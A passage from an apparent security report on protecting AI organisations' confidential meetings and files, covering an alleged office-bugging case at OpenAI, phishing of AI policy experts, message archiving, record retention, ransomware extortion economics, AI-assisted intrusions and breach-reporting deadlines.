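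Prosecutors allege that he began by finding out where the executives met. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* describes questions he allegedly asked a productivity tool about building addresses, room capacities, calendars and where leaders and outside partners held meetings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises official documents and other news reports, places these questions between 17 August and 16 September.

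Starting on 24 September, someone allegedly used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build a recorder, hide it and encrypt its memory card. The requests also covered listening live through a web browser, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the device was about the size of a thumb and that the model sells for $24.

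In a court filing on 18 October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan was in frequent contact over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and HUMAIN, the state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. But prosecutors did not allege that the royal had told him to plant the device or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince*. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes them suggesting that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

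Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the defence would investigate what had happened and who was responsible. Pernik also pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording law, not with acting as a foreign agent.

By late November the spying theory looked weaker, even though the evidence of recording looked stronger. Prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The following week they told the court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for his work, so its presence doesn't prove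 theft. On 24 November the judge, Alex Tse, granted him release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

It is unclear whether any of the 540 recordings came from the executive conference room. OpenAI had recovered no files from the memory card in the device it found there, according to the Los Angeles Times's description of the complaint. A company in that position has to assume that the thief heard every meeting since somebody last searched the room.

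Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but a booking rule doesn't keep anyone from walking in. The room also had no camera until after staff found the device. The new camera allegedly recorded Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. A company can protect such a room cheaply by locking the door between meetings and keeping executives' calendars out of the tools that all employees can search.

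### Invitations from impostors

Outsiders can also get into private discussions by pretending to belong there. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the US security company Proofpoint, describes how a group it calls TA419 tried to steal the logins of American AI policy experts in July 2026. The group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude.

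Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) explains how the July attack worked. The first email asked the expert to join an invented advisory committee on AI policy, or to contribute to a Senate report on export controls, and contained no harmful link. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake version of Microsoft's file-sharing service, OneDrive. The fake page passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft's real servers and captured the session cookie, the data that keeps a user logged in.

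A one-time code therefore gave no protection. A passkey would have stopped this trick, because it works only on the website its owner created it for. But it would not stop malicious software on the victim's computer from copying the cookie after a genuine login.

*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the hackers targeted Microsoft 365 accounts. These accounts can hold years of email, calendars and shared drafts, so an intruder who gets into one expert's account can also read what dozens of colleagues wrote in confidence.

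The evidence that the group works for China is circumstantial. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that Proofpoint based its judgement on the group's malicious software, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. The group approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than steal technology. The experts' drafts and correspondence would be more useful for that purpose than a stolen model.

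### Company forums and archived messages

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. According to the newspaper, the company had not told the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and had not told the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

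A hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is only partly reassuring, because employees had evidently discussed valuable details there, and an intruder needed just one employee's access to read them.

In late October 2026, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the exposed data included some business contacts and basic account records, and did not mention model details. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters, so the company's claim that it reached discussions of model details remains unconfirmed.

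Messaging apps with end-to-end encryption remove some of this risk. Only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message, so a hacker who breaks into the company that runs the service cannot read it. This protection ends if somebody sends a readable copy elsewhere.

TeleMessage sold modified versions of Signal and other messaging apps to organisations that had to keep records of their staff's conversations. Its version of Signal sent a copy of each message to an archive. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into TeleMessage in about 20 minutes and obtained the contents of some messages. Days earlier, a photographer had pictured Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using the app at a cabinet meeting. The hacker did not obtain Waltz's messages, but Reuters later identified more than 60 government users in the leaked data. TeleMessage's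 owner suspended the service.

Readable messages passed through TeleMessage's own server, so the hacker did not have to break Signal's encryption. An organisation that has to archive its messages should therefore have each device encrypt the archive copy with a key that the supplier doesn't hold. The organisation can still search the archive, but an intruder at the supplier sees only encrypted text. The key becomes valuable as a result, so the organisation has to keep it away from the staff who run the archive.

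Setting messages to disappear after a week reduces what an intruder can find on a lost phone or hacked account. But a recipient can photograph the screen, and neither encryption nor deletion helps if the wrong person is in the group. In March 2025 Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which senior officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen.

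### A two-day meeting with 30 participants

Suppose a research institute invites 30 people from eight countries, including officials, company staff and academics, to a two-day meeting. They will discuss what governments should do if a company discovers that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The institute should expect OC3 attackers, such as criminal groups, and possibly an OC4 operation by an intelligence agency that wants to know another country's position.

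**Invitations.** The institute could phone each person before emailing them, on a number it already had or found independently. Email alone is quicker, but an impostor can send one that looks identical. If each of the 30 invitees had a 3% chance of falling for a convincing fake, the chance that at least one did would be about 60%. Thirty calls of 15 minutes take one member of staff a working day, which is worth it for a meeting of this kind. During the call, the institute can say which address it will write from and that it will never send a link to a login page. It should also email people separately, because a shared list of recipients would show anyone who broke into one account whom to impersonate next.

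**Identity checks.** Checking passports at the door is more secure than relying on name badges, which anyone can wear, and takes a minute or two per person. The institute should look at each passport without copying it, since 30 stored scans could be stolen. Last-minute substitutes are a bigger problem, because a ministry may send someone whom nobody at the meeting has met. The institute can turn substitutes away, which may leave a country unrepresented, or phone the ministry to confirm each one. Phoning is usually better, as long as the institute doesn't use a number the substitute supplied.

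**Devices.** Spyware can turn a phone into a microphone without its owner noticing, and 30 participants may bring 60 phones and laptops. Leaving devices outside the room is safer than asking people to switch them off, because someone may forget and some spyware can make a phone look as if it is off. But it makes the meeting harder to attend, especially for carers and for officials who have to be reachable, so the institute needs a staffed telephone for urgent calls. It also needs exceptions for medical devices such as hearing aids, and someone to guard the devices left outside, because a cabinet full of officials' phones would be a more valuable target than the meeting. The inconvenience is justified for a discussion of countries' negotiating limits, but not for prepared talks that the speakers will publish anyway.

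**The room.** A hotel is neutral and easy to book, but the institute doesn't know its staff or who used the room the day before. In its own offices, the institute can control who enters, though its employees will know where the meeting is. A government's secure room gives the best protection against outside listeners, but foreign delegations may reasonably suspect the host government of listening. The institute's own offices are the best compromise if it can lock and guard the room overnight.

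Someone has to search whichever room the institute uses. Equipment that detects radio signals will find a transmitter, but may miss a recorder that only stores sound. An ordinary 32-gigabyte memory card can hold more than 1,000 hours of speech at telephone quality, so such a recorder doesn't need to transmit anything during a two-day meeting. A physical search is easier if the institute first removes the television and anything else not needed for the meeting. If the institute repeats the search each morning, a recorder planted at lunch on the first day will capture one afternoon instead of a day and a half.

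**Automatic transcription.** Many video-calling services can now transcribe speech, label each speaker and send everyone a summary. Some participants also use their own note-taking software, which may record a meeting without the organiser knowing. The software usually sends the audio to a supplier's servers, so the supplier also holds a record of everything people said.

A transcript helps people who are deaf or working in a second language, and it frees someone from taking notes. But it also records remarks that no human note-taker would have written down. Fourteen hours of discussion comes to about 126,000 words, which fit in a file of less than a megabyte. A thief with a language model could find each country's concessions in that file in minutes.

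The software may also send the transcript to the wrong people. In 2024 the engineer Alex Bilzerian said that the transcription service Otter had emailed him the transcript of a video call with investors, including hours of their private conversation after he left.

The institute could ban transcription, permit live captions that nobody saves, or transcribe on a laptop with no network connection. Unsaved captions give people who have trouble following the discussion most of the benefit of a transcript, with far less risk. The software should run on the institute's own computer, because an outside supplier might save captions that the participants thought were temporary. The ban on participants' own devices also keeps out their note-taking software. The institute should avoid remote participation if it can, because it can't control what is running on a computer in another country.

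**Notes.** The institute also has to choose how much to write down. The table gives the main options.

| Record | What a thief would learn | Why the institute might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with names | Nearly everything, including who wavered | It settles disputes about what people said |
| Minutes with names | Each participant's main position | Governments can hold one another to their statements |
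| Summary without names | The arguments, and sometimes who probably made them | People who weren't there can use it |
| Decisions and reasons | Little beyond what the participants plan to announce | It is the cheapest to protect |

A summary without names is probably best for this meeting, because it would serve the people who have to act on the discussion and it follows the Chatham House Rule. But leaving out names isn't always enough. If only one participant comes from a country with a large chip industry, a sentence about "a country with a large chip industry" identifies the speaker. Someone who attended should check the summary for such clues.

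Participants will also want their own notes. Banning notes would be safest, but people who have to report to a ministry would then write everything down from memory afterwards, on their own laptops in a hotel room. The institute can hand out paper notebooks and ask participants to leave out names. It could also collect the notebooks and post them back later, but officials may not be willing or allowed to hand over their notes.

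**Circulation.** Emailing a draft for comments is convenient, but it puts copies in 30 mailboxes, and the replies reveal who wanted which sentence removed. An online workspace with passkeys lets the institute see who opened the draft and withdraw access later, although some governments won't let their staff use an unfamiliar service. The institute can also show the text on a screen during the last hour of the meeting and have participants agree on it before they leave, so there are no drafts to steal. Officials who need approval from home can't agree on the spot, so the institute may have to give them a numbered paper copy and a deadline for objections.

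### Keeping a record for 30 days or five years

Suppose the institute does make a transcript, and thieves have a 4% chance each year of breaking into the system that stores it. If the risk stays constant, the chance that they get the transcript within *t* years is

1 − 0.96^t

| How long the institute keeps it | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.08% |
| 30 days | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 1% |
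| 1 year | 4% |
| 5 years | 18% |
| 10 years | 34% |

Thirty days is long enough to write a summary and settle objections to it. Keeping the transcript for five years rather than thirty days makes exposure about 55 times as likely, so the institute would need a good reason to keep it that long.

Early deletion also reduces what a single break-in exposes. If the institute meets monthly and keeps each transcript for five years, it will eventually hold 60. If it deletes each one after 30 days, it will usually hold one. The chance of a break-in this year is 4% either way, but with early deletion the thief would usually get one transcript instead of 60.

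These figures assume only one copy exists. Suppose the institute deletes its own copy after 30 days, but five of the 30 participants forget to delete theirs. If each of those copies has a 1% chance of exposure a year, the chance that at least one leaks within five years is about 22%, which is higher than if the institute had kept a single copy throughout. This is a strong reason not to send out a transcript at all, since participants can easily forget to delete it and the institute usually can't check whether they have.

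Backups extend the life of a file too. If the institute's backup system keeps everything for another 90 days, a transcript deleted after 30 days lasts for 120, and its chance of exposure rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. The institute can exclude the transcript from backups and accept a small risk of losing it. It can also encrypt the transcript with a key used only for that file and destroy the key after 30 days, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. This works only if the key is not stored in the same backups.

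No retention period helps against an intruder who already has access when the meeting takes place. If there is a 1% chance of that, the total risk over 30 days is about 1.3%, and deleting the transcript after an hour would only lower it to 1%. Reducing the risk further would require preventing intrusions, not making the record, or keeping it only on paper or on a laptop without a network connection, where someone who controls the institute's email can't access it.

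### When the law requires a record

An organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to keep any relevant records, even ones it no longer needs. This obligation is known as a litigation hold. In US federal courts, if a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent, the judge can tell jurors to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or can decide the whole case against that party.

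Google ran into this problem when the games company Epic sued it over the Google app store. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and employees were left to decide which ones to save. In 2023 the judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence and told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt its case, which Epic went on to win. A short retention period is therefore safe only if someone has the authority to suspend it and does so promptly.

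Public bodies also have legal duties to preserve records. US federal officials who conduct government business on a private messaging account must copy the messages to an official account or forward them there within 20 days. In the United Kingdom, once someone has requested a record under the Freedom of Information Act, it is a crime to destroy it to prevent its release. Some officials at the meeting of 30 may therefore have to file notes that the institute would like them to destroy. The institute should ask about this before the meeting and tell everyone the answer. Otherwise, participants who expect complete secrecy may say things that a journalist can later obtain legally.

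A court can also make a supplier keep data that its customers have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers believed the conversations might contain evidence of copyright infringement. OpenAI objected that the order would override the privacy choices of people outside the dispute, but a more senior judge upheld the order in June.

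The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and many business users of OpenAI's API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or companies whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had saved under the order, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

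If an employee of the institute had pasted its transcript into an ordinary ChatGPT account in June 2025 to get a summary, then deleted the conversation, OpenAI would still have had to keep the copy. The institute would have expected it to be gone within 30 days. A supplier can promise to delete data only if the law allows it. For sensitive material, the institute should use a service that never stores the data, or run the software on its own machines.

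There is also a case for keeping records that no law requires. Short minutes may not show what a company's directors knew about a danger, because whoever writes them can leave out anything embarrassing. Deleting everything after 30 days protects directors from investigators as well as thieves.

A sealed copy can partly address this concern. The company encrypts one full record, stores it offline with an outside custodian, and divides the key so that no single person can open it. If the custodian has a 0.2% chance of losing control of the record each year, the risk over five years is about 1%, compared with 18% for the system in the earlier example. That risk is reasonable for records of decisions that could endanger the public, but not for those of routine meetings. The company also has to tell people in advance that the record exists and that a court could order the custodian to open it.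 Some of them will speak less freely as a result.

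## Responding to theft and extortion

A criminal gang that steals an AI company's files usually tells the company, because it can't collect a ransom otherwise. The company then faces a demand and a deadline while unsure whether the gang has what it claims. An intelligence service stays silent, because the company would otherwise change its plans and close the way in. The company may have only a strange log entry as evidence, and may never learn whether anyone took anything.

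### Noticing a silent theft

An institute can catch a quiet intruder by planting decoy files that nobody has a reason to open. It could put a document called "final answer key" among its real test files and have the system alert the security team when someone reads it. A decoy can also contain the password to an account that only raises an alarm when someone logs in. This works even if the thief reads the file on another computer, as long as they try the password.

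Suppose 10 of the 1,000 files in a store are decoys. A thief who opens 50 files at random has about a 40% chance of opening at least one decoy, but a thief who opens only five has about a 5% chance. Giving the decoys tempting names makes a thief more likely to open one. Employees who know which files are decoys can avoid them, so very few people should have the list. Backup and search programs read every file, so the alarm that goes off when a decoy is opened has to be set to ignore them. An intruder who takes over one of those programs can read the decoys unnoticed.

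Access logs can reveal an account that opens files from a project its owner never worked on, or a backup program that sends data to a new address. The logs help only if the intruder can't alter them and they go back far enough. RAND's researchers thought most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, so a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would often have records of only the end of an intrusion.

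Government agencies sometimes know about a theft before the victim does, for example because they find the victim's files on a server they are watching. To protect their sources, they may pass on little more than a network address and a date. The warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the US Democratic National Committee to warn that Russian hackers were in its network. According to the New York Times, the call went to a help-desk contractor who wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. The hackers stayed for months. A company should give the agencies a named contact in advance and agree on a way for that person to check who is calling.

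Investigators often find that an intruder could reach a secret but can't tell whether the intruder copied it. If someone had access for 60 days and the logs cover only the last 20, clean logs can't rule out copying during the first 40. The owner then has to decide whether the risk justifies the cost of acting. If new test questions cost $300,000 and relying on a leaked set would do $5 million of harm, the owner should replace the questions once the chance of theft exceeds 6%. Passwords and encryption keys are so easy to replace that the owner should do so on any reasonable suspicion of theft.

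Some secrets can't be replaced, but the owner can still limit the damage:

| What the thief may have | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Assume that someone can run the model without its safeguards, and warn the people it could be used against |
| A training method | Plan for a shorter lead over rivals, and protect the next method better |
| Test questions and answers | Replace them, and treat scores since the break-in as doubtful |
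| Records of private discussions | Change the negotiating position, and warn people whose remarks could be used to blackmail them |

The owner of stolen information may sometimes gain by hiding that it has noticed the theft. If a delegation quietly changes its negotiating plan after a state steals it, a state that trusts the stolen copy will prepare for the wrong plan. Silence is much harder to justify when a stolen model could be used to attack hospitals, because the hospitals need time to prepare.

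### Locked files and stolen copies

In double extortion, a gang copies the victim's files, locks the originals, and demands payment both for the key and for keeping its copy private. A backup can replace the locked files, but it can't stop the gang from releasing its copy, and the backup is another copy the gang could steal.

Many gangs now steal data without locking it. Of the extortion claims that the cyber insurer Resilience handled in 2025, 57.6% involved only theft, 29.4% involved both theft and locking, and 13% involved only locking (Resilience, *Risk Briefing*, 2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware* that the theft-only share rose from 49% in the first half of the year to 65% in the second. These figures cover only one insurer's customers, so they leave out companies that had no insurance.

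Backups are still worth having. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* attributes two-thirds of decisions to pay to unavailable backups. Veeam sells backup software, but its explanation is plausible because some intruders quietly change the backup settings and wait for the good copies to expire before they lock the files. But 30% of victims with fully working backups paid in 2025, according to figures from the security consultancy S-RM in IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026). Many of them probably paid because they feared the attackers would publish their data.

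### How many victims pay

No one has a complete count of victims or payments. The figures come from three kinds of organisation, each of which sees different cases.

Coveware, which Veeam owns, helps victims respond to extortion and publishes figures from its own cases every quarter. Its rates in the table come from Veeam, Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026) and two Coveware reports, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). S-RM also reports on its own cases. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, made the estimate reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*.

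| Whose figure | Cases covered | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its clients, all extortion | 23% in the third quarter of 2025, 20% in the fourth, 19% in the second quarter of 2026, just over 20% in the third |
| Coveware | Its clients, theft only | 19% in the third quarter of 2025, 15% in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more in the third |
| S-RM | Its clients, ransomware | 24% in 2025, up from 14% in 2024 |
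| Chainalysis | Estimate for ransomware victims in general | 28% in 2025, down from 62.8% in 2024 |

Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026) warns that Coveware's cases are "not a representative market sample". Victims who hire a specialist probably get better advice than those who deal with a gang alone.

The sources agree that most victims now refuse to pay, but they disagree about the trend. Chainalysis's payment rate more than halved in a year, but Coveware's quarterly rate was already between 25% and 36% in 2024, so part of the fall Chainalysis found may come from how it counts victims. By contrast, S-RM's clients became more likely to pay.

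The size of payments varies even more. Coveware's clients paid a median of $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026, while Chainalysis put the median for 2025 at $59,556. Gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), though a listing is only the gang's claim.

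Refusing to pay has been most effective against mass thefts, in which a gang uses one software flaw to steal data from hundreds of organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25% of victims paid in the CL0P gang's first such campaign, in 2021, around 20% in one in early 2023, and 2.5% in another a few months later. In 2024 Coveware saw no victim pay. It now expects some gangs to go back to locking files, so a company that drops its backups because theft is more common could be unprepared.

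### What a payment is worth

A payment for silence is worth at most the loss from publication multiplied by how much the payment reduces the chance of publication:

(chance if the victim refuses − chance if it pays) × loss

If paying lowers the chance of publication from 90% to 60%, and publication would cost the victim $50 million, then paying is worth at most 30% of $50 million, or $15 million. A victim that considers only the $50 million might mistakenly think a $20 million demand is worth paying.

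The real reduction may be smaller. According to Muncaster, Resilience found that stolen data eventually leaked in 30 to 40% of cases where the victim paid and 40 to 50% of cases where the victim refused. At the midpoints of those ranges, paying lowers the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points, and the ceiling falls to $5 million. Across the full ranges, the ceiling could be anywhere from zero to $10 million.

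That comparison is rough. Victims with the most damaging secrets may be more likely to pay, and gangs may be more eager to exploit those secrets. If so, the figures understate how much payment helps. Resilience also can't count private sales that nobody noticed.

The loss in the formula should include only costs that silence would avoid. Paying a gang doesn't remove a duty to notify the people whose data it stole, and Coveware thinks paying does little to prevent lawsuits. If $20 million of the $50 million is for notices, investigations and legal claims that will come anyway, the ceiling at a 10-point reduction is $3 million.

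The payment creates another secret. In 2026 someone leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that targets law firms, and the chats identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents quiet. Resilience says that plaintiffs in breach lawsuits have asked in court why companies paid the criminals instead of the people whose data was stolen.

A victim whose secret will soon lose its value may only need to delay. If a delegation's negotiating position will be obsolete in three weeks, keeping the gang talking until then may protect it without a ransom. But Coveware warns that gangs harass victims who engage with them, sometimes by making a false emergency call that sends armed police to an executive's home.

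The formula is a poor guide for hazardous information. If publishing a set of answers about making a pathogen could do $10 billion of harm, cutting the chance of publication by one percentage point would seem to justify paying $100 million. But the gang would infer from an offer that large that it had something far more valuable than ordinary business files, and could then look for other buyers. The holder should call the government before replying to the gang.

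Refusing to pay can also do harm. The Berlin state government refused to pay 30 bitcoins to a gang called Rhysida, which then published about 5.8 terabytes of stolen data, according to Help Net Security.

### Why a thief cannot prove deletion

A victim that pays a gang to delete stolen files can't verify that every copy is gone, whereas it can test a key bought to unlock encrypted files. The gang can film itself deleting a file, but it may still have another copy on a different computer.

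In February 2024, police in several countries seized the servers of LockBit, once the largest ransomware group, and found data that victims had paid to have deleted. LockBit had attacked about 7,000 victims over two years, and investigators concluded that it had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, according to Veeam. LockBit could secretly keep the data without hurting its business as long as nobody looked inside its servers. Before the seizure, many advisers had reasoned that LockBit would keep its promises because breaking them would be bad for business.

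PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid about $3 million after a breach and received a video that supposedly showed the stolen data being deleted. Within weeks, according to Resilience, school districts were getting extortion demands over the same data.

A gang may be unable to keep its promise even if it intends to. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole data from Klue, a company that collects information about its customers' competitors. Klue reportedly paid, but a second gang also had some of the data and began making its own demands. A Coveware specialist said in an interview in ASCII.jp that the second gang had stolen its copy from Icarus.

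Payment may also attract further demands. Mishcon de Reya's *Why ransomware resilience is replacing negotiation* cites a Proofpoint survey in which 37% of organisations that had paid faced a second demand. One victim in the Coveware interview paid eight times. Veeam reports that 69% of those who paid said they had been attacked more than once, but it doesn't give the figure for those who refused, and a company with weak security could suffer repeated attacks whether or not it pays. The 37% is more worrying, because an organisation that has just paid has shown that the data matters and that money is available.

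Police seizures can recover stolen data without rewarding the gang. When police took over the KillSec gang's leak site, they secured at least 110 terabytes of victims' data, according to SecurityWeek. Copies may remain elsewhere, so the victims still have to act as if their secrets have leaked.

### Two claims against Nvidia

On 18 November 2026 a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added the chipmaker Nvidia to its leak site, with a clock counting down to 28 November. It posted no files and didn't describe what it had taken. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* noted earlier allegations that the group had exaggerated its victim numbers, claimed incidents that weren't its own and recycled old data.

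TechRadar's *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating a possible breach at another company and had "found no indication that Nvidia systems or networks were affected." Infobae's *Un grupo de ransomware afirma haber robado 650 GB de datos* (2026) reports that The Gentlemen published samples of the alleged data after the deadline passed, apparently without a payment.

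On 3 December another group, INC Ransom, claimed to have stolen about 650 gigabytes from Nvidia and gave the company 21 days to respond. It said the files covered projects from 2019 to 2026, including prototypes of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform and joint work with Oracle and Meta. It posted 25 screenshots, some marked "NVIDIA Confidential", along with phone numbers that it said belonged to executives and employees. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers*, the material also referred to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier.

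INC said its breach was new and unrelated to earlier incidents, but it is unclear whether its files are copies of The Gentlemen's. By 4 December, Nvidia had not commented on INC's claim, and the technology news site The Register had been unable to verify it. The deadline was 24 December.

INC's screenshots and Nvidia's statement about The Gentlemen could both be accurate, because a thief can get confidential Nvidia documents from a supplier without entering Nvidia's network. Where the thief found the files matters when the owner decides which access to cut off, but the loss is the same either way.

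The screenshots suggest that INC has some internal documents, but not that it has 650 gigabytes of them. Even a genuine list of files may show only that an intruder saw their names. A company should choose several files from the gang's list, ask for them, and compare them with its own copies. The newest date in the files shows roughly when the theft happened. If each supplier received a slightly different version, the differences can also show whose copy leaked. A company that pays before checking could be paying to keep data secret that another gang has already published.

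### When AI runs the attack

In 2025, Anthropic described two cases that show how AI can speed up attacks. In August it reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and work out how much to demand from them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work.

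Artex, a program that uses AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses, was made public on the software-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security tests. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and other hackers were using it. Some intrusions went from first targeting a network to gaining high-level access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this was the fastest case, not the average.

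Copying 650 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about an hour and a half. In the fastest case, an attack that began at midnight could be over before 5 a.m. If the engineer on duty needs permission from a sleeping executive to disconnect a server, the company will probably be too late. It should give that engineer the authority in advance and let software block an account automatically when there are strong signs of an attack. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists three such signs: bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to logins or permissions, and large data transfers. Artex's activity on a network is conspicuous, so the company may well detect it, but responding in time is difficult.

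Automatic blocking will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Suppose there are two false alarms a month, and each stops 200 people for half an hour, at $150 an hour per person. That costs $360,000 a year. If blocking lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million theft by five percentage points, it saves an average of $2.5 million a year, so the interruptions are worth it.

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen* that almost half of ransomware victims lose data before they detect the intrusion. Responding quickly to an alarm can't prevent these thefts, but limits on outgoing data work even before anyone has noticed an intruder.

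AI also shortens the time between a theft and a targeted threat, because a gang no longer has to read thousands of files to find the embarrassing ones. The victim can also use AI to search its own copies, and should try to find those files first.

### The first 72 hours

A company that discovers a break-in could work in this order:

1. In the first hour, put one person in charge and move the discussion to phones or accounts set up in advance. The intruder may be reading the company's email and chat.
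2. By the fourth hour, stop the loss. Disconnect the affected stores from the outside but leave the machines on, because switching them off erases evidence in their memory. Copy the logs to a place the intruder can't reach.
3. By the twelfth hour, replace the passwords and keys the intruder may have, and end all open sessions. Do this all at once, so that the intruder can't use one stolen login to get around the loss of another.
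4. By the end of the first day, list what the intruder could reach, starting with the most dangerous item. Call the police, the insurer and outside lawyers, and warn anyone in immediate danger.
5. On the second day, check the thief's claims and tell the partners whose secrets were in the same place.
6. On the third day, send any reports that are due within 72 hours, decide how to answer a ransom demand, and prepare a public statement.

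Victims should preserve logs and evidence without delaying urgent containment, and then revoke the stolen logins. If these aims conflict, stopping the loss should come first, because a missing log makes an investigation harder, but nobody can retrieve stolen weights. This advice broadly follows the FBI's guidance on Artex, as described in Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026).

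A silent state intruder may call for a different order of response. Such an intruder often has several ways in, and closing one reveals that the company has noticed. If nothing valuable is within reach, investigators may do better by watching for a few days, finding every way in and closing them all at once. They shouldn't wait if the intruder could reach the weights of a dangerous model.

A company whose files have been locked by a gang will probably still be unable to work normally after 72 hours. A specialist quoted by Veeam said it can take four or five days, or longer, just to make the network safe enough to restore the first system. Even with the gang's decryption key, recovery takes eight days on average in Coveware's cases. Directors should know these figures beforehand, because paying for a quick recovery will look most attractive on the third day of a shutdown.

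### Whom to tell, and when paying is illegal

The law may require several reports about the same theft. The main deadlines are:

| Place | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US | Companies listed on the stock market, to investors | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors |
| US | Operators of critical infrastructure, to CISA, under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA | 72 hours for a serious incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment, once the final rule is in force |
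| California | Developers of the most advanced AI models, to the state's emergency office, under the law SB 53 | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU | Organisations that hold personal data, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| EU | Essential and important services, including cloud and data-centre companies, under the NIS2 directive | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month |
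| EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, under the AI Act | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
| UK | Organisations that hold personal data, to the Information Commissioner | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |

Some of these rules are changing. CISA postponed its final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, and a UK bill introduced that month would add a 24-hour warning requirement for essential services and extend the rules to data centres. A company's lawyers should confirm the current rules before an incident, because they will have little time during one.

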